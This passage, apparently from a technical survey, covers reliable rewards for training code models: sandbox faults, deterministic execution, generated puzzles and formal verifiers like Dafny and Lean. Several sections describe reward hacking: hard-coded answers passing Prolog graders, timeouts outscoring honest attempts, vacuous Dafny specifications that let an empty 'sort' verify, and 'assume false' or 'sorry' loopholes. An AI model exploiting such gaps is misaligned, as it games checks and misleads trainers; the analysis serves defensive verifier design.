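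The trained models nevertheless scored about the same. One 7-billion-parameter model reached 16.4% on SWE-bench Verified after training in containers and 16.8% after training in the lighter sandbox. The extra timeouts did not noticeably lower scores in these runs, although a small effect would be hard to detect at scores this low. The lighter sandbox also needed 89 GB instead of 605 GB to store the environments for SWE-bench Verified, and it prepared a training environment in about 23 seconds instead of 90.

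### Pinned packages and recorded replies

The trainer can make a test independent of the network by installing fixed versions of every package in advance and then disconnecting the sandbox. This requires storage and preparation time, and sometimes slows the test a little. In *LEGO-RL*, packaging the grading tools with each task raised the median grading time from 2.72 to 3.81 seconds, but the developers kept the change because it made rewards reproducible.

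The more serious problem is that the right packages depend on the solution. A bug may have two good fixes that need different versions of a library, and a package store built around the reference solution contains only the version that solution needs. Ding and colleagues reconstructed such a store, based on *LEGO-RL*'s published tools, for 11 Go programming tasks. The reference solution passed on all 11. But of 15 other patches that the benchmark had accepted, 6 failed in all three runs, and all 6 passed once they had their own packages. On one task, patches from three models each added a version of the same library that the reference solution didn't use.

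Ding and colleagues chose these tasks because the reference solution changed a package, so 6 in 15 isn't an estimate of how common the problem is. The result does show that making a run repeatable can introduce a false negative that repeats every time, and that checking the reference solution isn't enough to test an offline grader.

Simply disabling the network did less harm in their main experiment. They replayed patches that SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, had accepted. Disabling the network affected only 59 of the 281 patches they could evaluate. All 59 were in Go, and the offline grader rejected none of them. If the patches were independent and the true rejection rate were p, the chance of seeing no rejections would be (1 − p)⁵⁹, which falls to 5% at p = 4.95%, so the true rate could still be several per cent. A follow-up on more Go tasks was inconclusive because an intermittent crash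 made one reference solution fail in one of its three baseline runs.

Another option is to record network replies. A proxy between the program and the network stores everything the program receives on the first run and returns the stored replies on later runs. Ding and colleagues used a similar method to reproduce the original online grading inside disconnected containers. They noted which package files each patch's tests requested, downloaded them outside the container, and repeated this until no new requests appeared. A recording made from one solution would be less useful for another, since a new request has no stored reply. Making a separate recording for each solution avoids this, but the grader has to go online again for every new patch.

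### Recreated websites

A model learning to use websites can't work from recorded replies, because its own clicks and form entries change what it should see next. Real sites are also hard to reset. Chae, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, had a coding agent rebuild 149 sites from screenshots, each with a working server and its own database. Every task comes with a program that computes the expected answer from the database. For example, to find the cheapest apartment listing in Columbus, Ohio, the program sorts the listings by price.

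Rebuilding a site and generating its tasks took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average. The copies behave somewhat differently from the originals, and resetting them does not always restore the same starting state. In a small evaluation by four graduate students, 90% of tasks could be carried out, but the automatic judge was right in only 76% of cases. Most of its errors arose because resetting the database didn't preserve the random seeds used to fill it, so the reset site contained different data and the stored answer no longer matched. Chae and colleagues found that rerunning the validation programs reliably exposed these errors.

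They also fine-tuned two small models on successful attempts in the recreated sites. One, with 4 billion parameters, improved from 7.9% to 13.9% on a separate benchmark of web tasks. This is evidence that the recreated sites as a whole are useful, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of resettable state.

### Deterministic containers

A more thorough approach is to control every result that the operating system returns. Programs obtain the time, random numbers and file listings through system calls, which are requests to the kernel. DetTrace, a container system for Linux, intercepts these calls and replaces results that could vary. Its clock starts from a fixed default date, and it sorts directory listings before the program receives them. As *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* explains, everything DetTrace computes then depends only on the files present at the start.

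Those files still have to match. In the mailing-list discussion *Research on Reproducible Builds*, Navarro Leija (2020) recommends that all DetTrace users start from one agreed image, but calls this a bit clunky.

Intercepting system calls takes time, so programs that make them more often slow down more. Software builds that read and write many files had an average overhead of 3.49x under DetTrace, while programs that mostly calculate slow down less. The test suites of large software projects are probably more like the builds.

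Meta (2022) describes Hermit, DetTrace's successor, as a layer on top of the Linux kernel that translates system calls into deterministic versions. DiOS goes further and replaces the operating system with a small model of one. Ročkai, Baranová and colleagues (2019) report in *Reproducible Execution of POSIX Programs with DiOS* that a program run twice on the same input executes exactly the same instructions in the same order, even with several threads. DiOS mainly runs on a virtual machine designed for verifying programs, so it is unlikely to suit thousands of ordinary software projects.

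Even a deterministic container can run at different speeds. If the trainer stops it after 60 seconds of real time, a program that would otherwise pass can fail on a busy machine. Interception also slows every program, bringing it closer to the limit.

### Measurements from evaluation

The clearest measurement of how resource limits affect results comes from an evaluation, which tests a finished model without changing it. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic ran one of its Claude models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks that recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. It used six configurations that differed only in their resource limits. The strictest killed a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, and the most generous had no cap.

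The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a cap than with the strictest limit. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% with no cap. Up to three times the recommendation, success rates didn't change by more than chance would explain, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. These intermediate results don't support attributing the whole 6-point difference to crashes.

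Beyond that point, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, so avoided crashes can explain at most 1.6 points of the rise. Anthropic attributes the extra gain to approaches that work only with plenty of memory. On one statistics task, some models begin by installing several large Python packages and run out of memory in a small container before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed.

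A memory limit therefore affects both the reliability of the check and the set of correct solutions. The task x should state the limit. If it doesn't, changing a server setting can change whether an answer is in C(x).

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, giving tasks five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, possibly because the model's servers responded more slowly at busy times, but didn't measure this formally.

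In October 2026, Ding and colleagues tested whether finished patches get the same verdict when their tests are rerun. They took 1,929 saved patches from the archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that modifies its own coding agent and uses test results to compare versions. They re-graded each patch six times, three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one processor.

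Cutting processing power sixteenfold changed the majority verdict for only two patches, both from the same task. Those were also the only patches whose verdicts varied across repeated runs with four processors. The cut probably had so little effect because none of the 11,574 runs reached a time or memory limit.

More verdicts differed from the archive. For 23 patches (1.19%), all six new runs contradicted the recorded verdict:

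| Patches | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| 9 | Tests needed a web address that the new sandbox couldn't reach |
| 7 | The benchmark's maintainers had revised the list of required tests |
| 7 | Unknown; the disagreement disappeared on a second machine |

The last row shows that a verdict can stay the same across six runs on one machine and still change on another. In a further comparison, rebuilding the container images changed 16 majority verdicts (0.83%).

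None of these differences changed which version of the agent did best or how the system's three variants ranked. But the best version was 13 tasks ahead of the next, a margin Ding and colleagues knew before they started. With a smaller margin, the differences could have changed which version did best. The researchers also kept the system's search history fixed, so the experiment doesn't show whether a changed verdict early on would have led the system to build different agents.

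Anthropic found a gap of 6 points and Ding and colleagues found almost none, but the two results are compatible. Anthropic's models had to explore, install packages and write their solutions under the resource limits, while Ding and colleagues only ran the final tests. In reinforcement learning, the model's work and the final tests both take place in a sandbox, so stable grading alone is weak evidence that a whole rollout would earn the same reward on a different machine.

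### Measurements from training

In training, a sandbox fault can change the model as well as its score. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from the KwaiKAT team, gives the most detailed account of this problem. During training of the model's previous version, rewards rose slowly and some runs collapsed. The team first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort adjusting it. An audit then found that about 16% of sampled early rollouts contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox.

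One cause was disk space. At peak times, container images filled about 95% of disk space, the system deleted files almost continuously, and the resulting timeouts invalidated 6% to 7% of rollouts. Removing images earlier reduced this to below 1%. Another fault, which was harder to notice, was that environment variables set at start-up overrode the system's configuration. Some verifiers therefore read the wrong values, and 6% to 7% of samples received corrupted verdicts. Fixing this also brought the share below 1%.

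A fairly small error rate per rollout can affect a large share of the comparisons from which the model learns. If a trainer compares eight rollouts per task and errors are independent, an error rate of 6.5% would put at least one wrong reward in about 42% of the groups (1 − 0.935⁸). An error rate of 1% would affect about 8% of them.

The overall rate of sandbox errors fell from about 16% to below 2%, and training collapses became roughly ten times rarer. This before-and-after comparison had no control run, and the developers also changed other parts of the training system, including how it records the model's tokens, so the sandbox fixes may not explain all of the improvement. They probably contributed, though, because the improvement was large and corrupted verdicts are a plausible cause of unstable training.

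*LEGO-RL* describes three faults in the environment. In 2.5% of the inspected tasks, the grader applied the reference patch itself, so the result no longer depended on the model's work. Other graders needed network access they didn't have, and some projects had not built completely, which could look like a failure by the model. The developers removed the affected tasks after an audit, packaged the dependencies and made incomplete builds report an explicit error.

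Faults also occurred during individual rollouts. The system excluded 2.4% to 7.1% of them from training, depending on which agent program connected the model to the sandbox. Wall-clock timeouts were the main reason with one agent program and failed environment set-up with another, although the sandbox system was the same. (Whether a failed run should count as zero or not count at all is a separate decision.)

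Grading times in *LEGO-RL* show why a single time limit is hard to choose. Across 3,699 rollouts, the median was 4.1 seconds and 90% of gradings finished within 30 seconds, but the slowest 1% took more than 15 minutes. A one-minute limit would greatly reduce waiting but cut off some slow gradings, regardless of the patch's quality. *LEGO-RL* uses a separate limit for each stage, so that a delay in preparing the sandbox doesn't use up the time for the tests.

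Infrastructure faults can also look like a decline in the model's performance. In one diagnostic run, the average validation reward dropped from 0.556 to 0.150, but only 60 of 172 rollouts had reached the grader, and the rest had failed during set-up.

There is little controlled evidence that a more reliable sandbox produces a better model. Yan and colleagues ran six pairs of training runs, with and without a package of changes to grading that included checking every task and reusing sandboxes. The models trained with the changes scored 2.33 percentage points lower on unseen tasks. This drop can't be attributed to the checks or any other single change, because the package also removed three training tasks, and its limited supply of sandboxes made half of the gradings wait for a new one, for a median of 38.6 seconds.

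Watching the reward curve doesn't reliably reveal such faults. Gou and Lu deliberately altered observations, actions and rewards as they passed between four simulated robot tasks and the trainer. A threshold on the learning curve caught at most one faulty run in ten, unless the fault affected every value. Comparing separate records from the environment and the trainer step by step caught every fault of this kind in the three tasks where they tried it. This added a median of 3% to training time in the one task where they measured the slowdown.

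Most of the faults that didn't show up in the curves did little damage to the final robot controllers. But those simulations gave a reward at nearly every step, so one wrong value mattered less than it would in a coding task with a single pass or fail at the end. Comparing records also can't detect an error in the environment itself. If a grader reads the wrong environment variable, both records will contain the same wrong reward.

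## Small languages and generated puzzles with one defined result

Containers, recorded network replies and intercepted system calls control things that a Python program can access. A domain-specific language can instead make those things inaccessible. For example, if the language has no instruction for reading the clock, the environment doesn't need to simulate a clock.

### A language with six operations

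*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) uses a very small language whose programs change a single integer with six possible operations: add 1, subtract 1, double, triple, negate and square. Each task has a hidden random program of four operations. A candidate program's score is the share of eight test inputs on which its output matches the hidden program's.

Suppose the full definition of such a language also includes these rules:

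- Operations run from left to right.
- Integers are exact, however large they get.
- Each operation takes one step, and a program that goes over 20 steps returns `out of steps`.
- A result consists of decimal digits without leading zeros, after a minus sign if it is negative.

Here is one program, run by hand on the input 3:

```
double     6
add 1      7
square    49
negate   -49
```

The result is −49 in every process and on every machine. Running the operations from right to left would give 20, so the definition has to fix the order. Each integer also has only one permitted spelling, so a verifier can compare results as text without the earlier problem of equal values written differently, such as 1/2 and 0.5. The task has to tell the model which spelling to use. A language with fractions could get the same benefit by requiring lowest terms.

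Most of the faults of a Python sandbox have no counterpart in this language:

| In a Python sandbox | In the six-operation language |
|---|---|
| Random numbers, the clock, files and the network can affect the output | No operation reads any of them |
| The order of a set can change between processes | The only value is one integer |
| Threads can interleave differently | Operations run one at a time |
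| Sums of fractions can differ in the last digit | Integers are exact |
| A busy machine can push a program past its time limit | The limit counts steps |
| A program can run out of memory | Still possible if the step limit is too high |

The last row comes from squaring. If a program starts with 2 and squares it twenty times, the result takes up about 131 kilobytes, and after forty times it takes up about 137 gigabytes. A step budget therefore limits the total work only if the work in each step is also limited. The language could return a defined error for any number above a certain size, or count operations on longer numbers as more steps. Either rule gives the same result on every machine.

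A step budget is fairer than a time limit because the result doesn't depend on how busy the machine is. A program that needs 1,200 steps passes with a budget of 2,000 on both an idle machine and a crowded one, although it takes longer on the crowded one. The trainer still needs a generous time limit to catch broken machines. The language also has to define what counts as a step. Otherwise, a faster version of the interpreter might merge two operations into one and change whether a program near the limit passes.

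Tests can also prove more in such a small language than in Python. Every program in the language computes a polynomial in x, and the one above computes −(2x + 1)². With four operations, the highest power is 16, which takes four squarings. Two different polynomials of degree 16 or less can agree on at most 16 inputs, so two such programs that agree on 17 inputs agree on all of them.

A few examples can fit more than one rule, as in AZR's program prediction. Doubling and squaring both turn 0 into 0 and 2 into 4, so a task that shows only those two pairs should accept any program that fits them rather than require the hidden rule.

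Reddy M and Karmakar used their language to compare two ways of choosing the best of many candidate programs. When they chose by running the programs, the average score rose from 0.079 with one candidate to 0.831 with 2,048. The other method used a simple learned model that looked only at which operations a program contained and how long it was. With this method, the score rose until about 512 candidates, then fell to 0.104 at 2,048. They didn't train a language model in the experiment. The results support running programs over judging them by surface features, but don't show whether a small language works better than Python.

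### Starlark and WebAssembly

Starlark and WebAssembly are two existing designs with similar restrictions. Neither comes from machine learning.

Starlark is a dialect of Python that Google created for the configuration files of Bazel, a software build tool. According to Google's *Starlark in Go*, the core language behaves identically on every run, with no random numbers, clocks or loops over collections in an unspecified order. Integers are exact, and dictionaries keep their keys in insertion order. The Python function that picked an arbitrary first word from a set would return the same word every time in Starlark.

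Bazel's *Starlark Language* also rules out recursion, in which a function calls itself. OSInet's *Differences with Python*, a set of informal notes, adds that Starlark has no `while` loops. The language's `for` loops go through a finite collection that the program can't extend while the loop is running, so every program eventually stops. A step budget is still necessary, because three nested loops of a million passes each make 10¹⁸ passes, which would take more than 300 years at a hundred million per second.

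The promise covers the core language within one implementation. An application that embeds Starlark can add its own functions, and a function that returns the current time would make results vary again. The implementations also differ. Google notes that strings are sequences of bytes in the Go version and of 16-bit codes in the Java version, so the length of a string with accented letters can differ between them.

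WebAssembly is much closer to the processor. It is a simple instruction format that compilers produce from programs written in C, Rust and other languages. Under the standard from the web organisation W3C (2026), a program cannot access its surroundings directly. To read a clock or a file, it has to call a function supplied by its host, the software that runs it. A trainer can leave these functions out, or supply a clock that always starts from the same date. A Python interpreter compiled to WebAssembly would also get its clock and hash seed from the host, so the trainer could keep the whole language and restrict only its surroundings.

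WebAssembly's developers maintain a list of the cases in which results can still vary. Most of them have a remedy:

| Exception | What a trainer can do |
|---|---|
| Replies from host functions | Supply fixed replies |
| Threads that share memory | Disable them |
| The exact bits and sign of a NaN result | Use the deterministic profile |
| Relaxed SIMD instructions, which process several numbers at once | Use the deterministic profile |
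| Features that only some implementations support | Use one version everywhere |
| Exhausted memory or call stack | Set fixed limits and keep memory in reserve |

WebAssembly's deterministic profile is a subset of the language that removes incidental variation. According to WebAssembly's *Profiles*, two instructions in this subset can still give different results, because a request for more memory may fail. The program can then continue on a different path, so a memory shortage on the machine could change its output without causing a crash.

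The definitions of Starlark and WebAssembly do not set a step budget, but interpreters for both can impose one. No published RLVR experiment seems to reward models for programs run in either language, so both are only candidates. Starlark has the practical advantage of being almost a subset of Python, which models already write well.

### Generators, difficulty levels and checkers

A trainer also needs thousands of tasks. A generated environment is a program that produces them on demand. In *RLVE*, Zeng and colleagues build each environment from a text template, a generator that fills it with random values, and a verifier. The generator takes a difficulty level, so in the sorting environment, lists have 3 numbers at level 0 and about 20 at level 20. The model has to write out the sorted list without running any code.

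Adjusting the difficulty keeps tasks useful during training, because a group of rollouts that all succeed or all fail has no effect on the model. *RLVE* starts every environment at level 0 and opens the next level once the model gets at least 90% of its answers right at the highest level so far. It then draws tasks from the four highest open levels. In a sorting test with only the two easiest levels, the share of tasks the model could still learn from fell to zero.

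*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar library of more than 100 generators with verifiers. Its developers aim for unambiguous rewards, among other things, and prefer tasks with many possible answers. A verifier for a yes-or-no puzzle can be perfectly reliable and still reward half of all guesses, whereas ten different numbers can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders.

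Later collections include *TRON* (2026), whose 520 environments generate pictures and questions about them, and *Reasoning Core* (2026), which comes with scorers that could serve as rewards. The experiments in *Reasoning Core* use supervised training instead, in which a model learns from finished answers.

### One solution or many

A verifier can safely compare an answer with a stored solution only if the puzzle has no other solution. Take this puzzle:

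```
Put 1, 2 and 3 into boxes A, B and C, one number in each.
Clue 1: A is smaller than B.
Clue 2: C is even.
```

There are six ways to fill the boxes. Clue 1 leaves (1, 2, 3), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 1), and clue 2 leaves only (1, 3, 2). A solver, which is a program that searches for solutions, can confirm that this is the only solution by searching twice. It finds (1, 3, 2), adds the condition that the answer must differ from it, and searches again. The second search finds nothing, so the verifier can compare answers with the stored solution.

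If the puzzle had only clue 1, the second search would find another arrangement. The generator could then add a clue, discard the puzzle, or keep it and have the verifier check that the boxes contain 1, 2 and 3 once each and that A is smaller than B. The verifier would accept any of the three arrangements that meet these conditions.

The second search has to cover every possibility, which can take far too long for large puzzles. If the solver stops at a time limit before finishing, it hasn't shown that the solution is unique. A property test is usually quick, but it must include every condition. In the puzzle with two clues, a verifier that tested both clues but omitted the rule about using each number once would accept (1, 2, 2).

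The property test works however many solutions a puzzle has, so it is the safer choice for most puzzles. Two of the tasks in *RLVE* use this test, and neither needs a solver. For Sudoku, the generator blanks random squares in a finished grid, and the verifier checks the model's answer against the rules. In the other task, the model gets a set of points with one-way connections and must find a route that visits every point exactly once. The generator first connects the points along a hidden route, so that at least one solution exists, and then adds more connections. These may make other routes possible, but the verifier only has to check the one the model proposes.

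In the integration environment, the generator picks a function, differentiates it, and gives the model the derivative to integrate. The verifier differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with the given derivative, so it correctly accepts answers that differ from the original function by a constant. The comparison relies on algebra software to recognise when two expressions are equal, which no program can always do for formulas of this kind.

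Counting tasks have a single correct number, but *RLVE* gives partial credit for some wrong ones. One environment asks how many arrangements of a list meet certain conditions. If the correct count is x and the model answers y, the reward is

$$\left(\frac{\min(x, y)}{\max(x, y)}\right)^{10}$$

and an answer in the wrong format gets −1. For a correct count of 100, the answer 99 earns about 0.90. Suppose that four of eight rollouts answer 100, three answer 99 and one writes no number. The rewards have a mean of about 0.71 and a standard deviation of about 0.65, so each wrong answer of 99 gets an advantage of about +0.29 and becomes more probable. The reward is repeatable and depends only on the task and the answer, but it doesn't meet the definition of an unambiguous reward, under which every wrong answer gets 0. Zeng and colleagues use it to penalise larger errors more heavily.

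An ambiguous sentence in a generator's template affects every task the generator produces from it. Zeng and colleagues tried having leading language models write environments, but found it hard to get unambiguous templates, valid problems and robust verifiers without human help, so they wrote all 400 environments by hand.

### What training on generated tasks achieved

Zeng and colleagues began with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of RLVR on about 136,000 problems. Training it on the 400 environments raised its average on six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 GPU hours. Training it for another 3,600 GPU hours on the old problems instead added 0.49 points. This comparison favors the environments, because the model had already learned most of what it could from the old problems.

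A fairer comparison started with a model that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. Zeng and colleagues trained one copy on their environments and another, with the same settings, on DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems. The first copy scored about 2 points higher on average. They call their method far cheaper because DeepMath-103K took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours to build, but they don't report what their own work on the 400 environments cost.

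The variety of training environments also mattered. Zeng and colleagues tested on 50 environments kept out of training, and accuracy rose as the number of training environments went from 1 to 4, 16 and 256, even though a single environment can generate unlimited tasks. All of these runs used the same kind of verifier, so they show that generated tasks are useful but not how much of the benefit comes from reliable rewards.

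Stojanovski and colleagues also found that skills carried over between kinds of puzzle. After training on algorithmic tasks, a model with 3 billion parameters improved from 23.8% to 52.9% on algebra and from 0.8% to 23.2% on geometry. But training on algebra or on games lowered scores by about 2 points on ARC, a test of visual patterns written as text.

Training on generated mathematics had mixed results on outside benchmarks. It raised two models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, by 0.5 points each, less than half the standard error. On MATH, a harder set, one model gained 1.1 points and the other 9.7. Formatting may explain part of the larger gain, because the training also rewarded proper formatting and the MATH prompts included no worked examples.

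### Prolog with the interpreter in the reward loop

The models in *RLVE* write answers, whereas Pennino, Raimondi and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Code*, trained models to write programs in Prolog. In this language, the programmer lists facts and rules, and the interpreter searches for values that satisfy a query. Prolog tries rules from top to bottom and the conditions within a rule from left to right, so a program that uses no outside data always produces the same first answer. Their interpreter, SWI-Prolog, is general-purpose and can also read clocks and files, so the experiment tests training in a less familiar language more than training in a restricted one.

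For each GSM8K problem, the model wrote a program and a query, and the interpreter ran them. A correct result earned +1, a wrong result −1, a syntax error −0.5, and no result within five seconds −0.1. Correct formatting could add about 1.6 to the reward.

These numbers create an odd incentive. If a program has a probability p of being correct, its expected reward is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1 - p) \cdot (-1) = 2p - 1$$

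which is below −0.1 whenever p is less than 0.45. On problems that the model usually gets wrong, a program that never finishes therefore earns more on average than an honest attempt. Giving wrong results and timeouts the same reward would remove this incentive. The limit also runs on wall-clock time, so a busy machine can turn +1 into −0.1. SWI-Prolog can limit the number of inferences instead.

The largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters, did badly at first. The table gives the share of test problems for which at least one of four attempts was correct:

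| Training method | Example in the prompt | Before training | After 1,500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 0.637 | 0.667 |
| Standard | Yes | 0.814 | 0.672 |
| Modified | No | 0.637 | 0.882 |
| Modified | Yes | 0.814 | 0.893 |

Under the standard method, the model's reasoning got shorter and shorter. Pennino and colleagues think this happened because the penalty for drifting from the original model kept the trained model too close to its old behavior. The modified method drops this penalty and adds a reward for reasoning of a certain length. All four rows used the same interpreter, so a sound source of reward didn't guarantee that training would help.

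The improvement from 0.637 to 0.882 also overstates how much the model learned from training. A single example in the prompt raised the untrained model to 0.814, probably by showing it the expected syntax and format. With that example, training added only about 0.08. The gain was larger on a harder set of word problems, from 0.588 to 0.717. On 20 general programming tasks, the best score with an example was 0.46, a gain of 0.20, or about four tasks.

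Some programs, mostly from smaller models, contained hard-coded numbers instead of the calculation. The verifier accepts a program that only states the final answer, because each problem has only one expected result. Running the program on the same problem with different numbers would expose the hard-coding.

### The costs of a small language

Small languages support fewer tasks than general-purpose ones. The six-operation language can express only certain polynomials, and a recursive sorting program has to be rewritten before it runs in Starlark. Repairing real software requires files, libraries and often a network, so it stays in a general-purpose sandbox. *RLVE* avoids part of this limitation because its models never write code. Its tasks can cover puzzles, algebra and competition problems, and only the people who write the verifiers need a programming language.

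**Models may not know the language.** If a model writes a valid and correct program 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one success. With a binary reward, the model learns nothing from the other groups. In the Prolog experiments, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, scored 0.00 and learned nothing without an example, but reached 0.13 after 1,000 steps with one example.

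Larger models did much better. In Lisp, which is also rare in training data, training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 0.572 to 0.876 without an example. A very small language also has the advantage that its complete definition fits in the prompt.

**Skills may not carry over to ordinary code.** One of *RLVE*'s six benchmarks, LiveCodeBench, tests ordinary programming. The model trained on generated environments did better on it than the one trained on DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems, but this doesn't show what the same effort on Python tasks would have achieved.

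In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) turned programming problems into questions in everyday language and ran accepted programs to get the expected answers. Reinforcement learning on these questions raised three models' average scores on code benchmarks by 2.4, 3.4 and 4.0 points. For the model that gained 2.4 points, the improvement came from basic Python problems and from predicting what programs do. Its score on HumanEval, which also requires writing functions, didn't change. The reported gains for the Absolute Zero Reasoner, which trains on Python programs, were larger, but they came from different models and a different mix of tests.

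No published experiment appears to compare a restricted language with Python at equal compute. Pu and colleagues came closest when they trained the same model by self-play in Python and in a small integer language, but they measured accuracy on different tasks for each language. A direct test would train on the same problems in both languages with equal compute, then evaluate both runs on ordinary programming tasks that neither had trained on.

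**The interpreter can be wrong.** Python has millions of users who notice its bugs, but a new language may have only one. Suppose the programmer of the six-operation language stores numbers in 32 bits, despite the rule about exact integers. Squaring 50,000 should give 2,500,000,000, but that number doesn't fit in 32 bits, so the interpreter returns −1,794,967,296. A model that works out the correct result then gets a reward of 0 every time.

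Comparing the interpreter with a second one, written independently from the same definition, would probably expose such a bug. For large languages, this comparison can cover only a sample of programs. The six-operation language has only 1,296 programs of four operations, and running all of them on every integer from −100 to 100 takes about 260,000 short runs. These runs would catch the fault in squaring 50,000 only if some program reached numbers of that size, and the program that squares four times does so from an input as small as 4.

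## Proof checkers and verified programming languages as the source of reward

Testing a program on every integer from −100 to 100 can miss a fault that appears only at 50,000. A proof can rule out that fault because it covers every input the task permits. In a verified programming language, a logical formula specifies what a function must do, and a program called a verifier tries to prove that the code always does it. The reward then depends on the formula rather than on the choice of test inputs.

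### One function, proved for every input

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for programs written in Rust. The Dafny method below returns the largest number in a list. It follows a Verus example from *Propose, Solve, Verify* (Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025).

```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
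  ensures exists i :: 0 <= i < |a| && a[i] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |a|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |a|
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
    invariant exists i :: 0 <= i < k && a[i] == m
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition, which permits only lists with at least one element. The two `ensures` lines are the postcondition that no element is larger than m and that m is an element of the list. These three lines form the specification. In training, the model typically receives the specification and has to write everything between the outer braces.

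The `invariant` lines state what is true each time the loop starts a pass. They don't affect the running program, but the verifier needs them. Dafny turns the code and its annotations into logical formulas and hands them to an SMT solver, a program that searches automatically for proofs about numbers, lists and similar objects. The proof has three steps:

1. Before the first pass, k is 1 and m is a[0], so the invariants hold for the one element seen so far.
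2. If they hold for the first k elements, comparing m with a[k] makes them hold for k + 1.
3. The loop stops when k equals the length of the list, and the invariants then imply the postcondition.

Dafny also proves that the loop ends and that no step reads outside the list. The argument doesn't depend on a particular list, so it covers lists of every length.

If the programmer instead writes `while k < |a| - 1`, the loop skips the last element. The program still returns the right maximum for [3, 1, 2], [10, 30, 20] and [5, 9, 7, 1], the three test lists from the second-largest-number task, because none of them ends with its largest element. Dafny rejects the program because the invariants don't cover the last element when the loop stops.

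### Lean and its kernel

Lean is a proof assistant, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a machine can check. A short theorem looks like this:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The statement comes before `:=` and the proof after it. This proof cites a fact from Lean's library. Longer proofs use tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "use induction" that may search through many possible steps.

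Tan (2026) explains in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that Lean converts the result of the tactics into a complete formal derivation, called a proof term, and that a small program called the kernel checks this term against the statement. A faulty tactic can therefore fail to find a proof, but it can't get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel is also faulty. Dafny and Verus require more trust, since an error in the solver or in the translation into formulas could lead them to accept an incorrect program.

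### What acceptance guarantees

Let P be the precondition, Q the postcondition and f the program. If the verifier V accepts, then

$$V(P, Q, f) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{for every input } x,\; P(x) \text{ implies } Q(x, f(x)).$$

This requires a sound verifier, meaning one that never accepts a false claim, and an answer from the model that contains no unproved assumptions. In Dafny, the line `assume false` makes the rest of a proof trivial, because anything follows from a false statement. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. The trainer has to bar such constructs and check that the model has not changed the specification. Tan's reward function compares the `requires` and `ensures` lines with the originals and checks for `assume false` and for an annotation that switches verification off. A search for `assume false` misses equivalents such as `assume 1 == 2`, so a ban should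 cover every `assume`.

The guarantee covers only the formal specification, which may differ from what its author meant. If the task is the formula itself, the set of correct answers C(x) contains exactly the programs that satisfy it, but if the formula is someone's translation of an English description, C(x) can differ from the set of programs that satisfy the formula.

### A sort that returns nothing

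A sorting function has to put its elements in order, so a first attempt at a specification might say only that.

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] <= r[j]
{
  r := [];
}
```

Dafny accepts this program. An empty list has no two elements in the wrong order, so the postcondition holds for every input. The obvious repairs leave gaps of their own:

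| Added requirement | Wrong result that still satisfies the specification |
|---|---|
| None | [2, 2, 1] becomes [] |
| Same length | [2, 2, 1] becomes [0, 0, 0] |
| Same length and same distinct values | [2, 2, 1] becomes [1, 1, 2] |
| Each value occurs equally often | None |

In Dafny, the last requirement is `multiset(r) == multiset(a)`. With it, every input has exactly one permitted output.

A weak specification is especially harmful in training because a program that exploits it is easy to verify. Suppose one of eight rollouts returns the empty list, and the other seven contain real sorting algorithms with incomplete proofs. The update then strongly favours the empty list and makes all seven real attempts less probable.

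A specification can also be vacuous, meaning it constrains nothing. If the precondition requires a number that is both positive and negative, no input satisfies it, so every program passes. Every program also passes if the postcondition is always true.

### How often specifications miss the meaning

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a specification permits more than one output for the same input. A specification is strong if its postcondition permits exactly one output for every permitted input, and weak if it permits more than one for some input. To prove strength, the paper's tool uses Dafny to check that any two permitted outputs for the same input are equal. To prove weakness, it looks for a second program that also verifies but returns a different output on a concrete input.

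Of 3,910 verified methods from two benchmarks, 3,323 (85%) had weak specifications. The benchmark had labelled one of these specifications as strong even though its postcondition required only a non-negative number. The method was supposed to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder, but a program that always returns 0 passes verification.

The 85% figure shows how little a successful proof may guarantee about the output, but it is not an error rate. A weak specification can be correct, since a task that asks for any valid route should permit several answers, and a strong one can define the wrong function. Experts also write specifications that are too weak. Silva and colleagues recount a study of IronFleet, a verified distributed system, in which researchers disabled the removal of duplicate requests and the broken system still passed verification.

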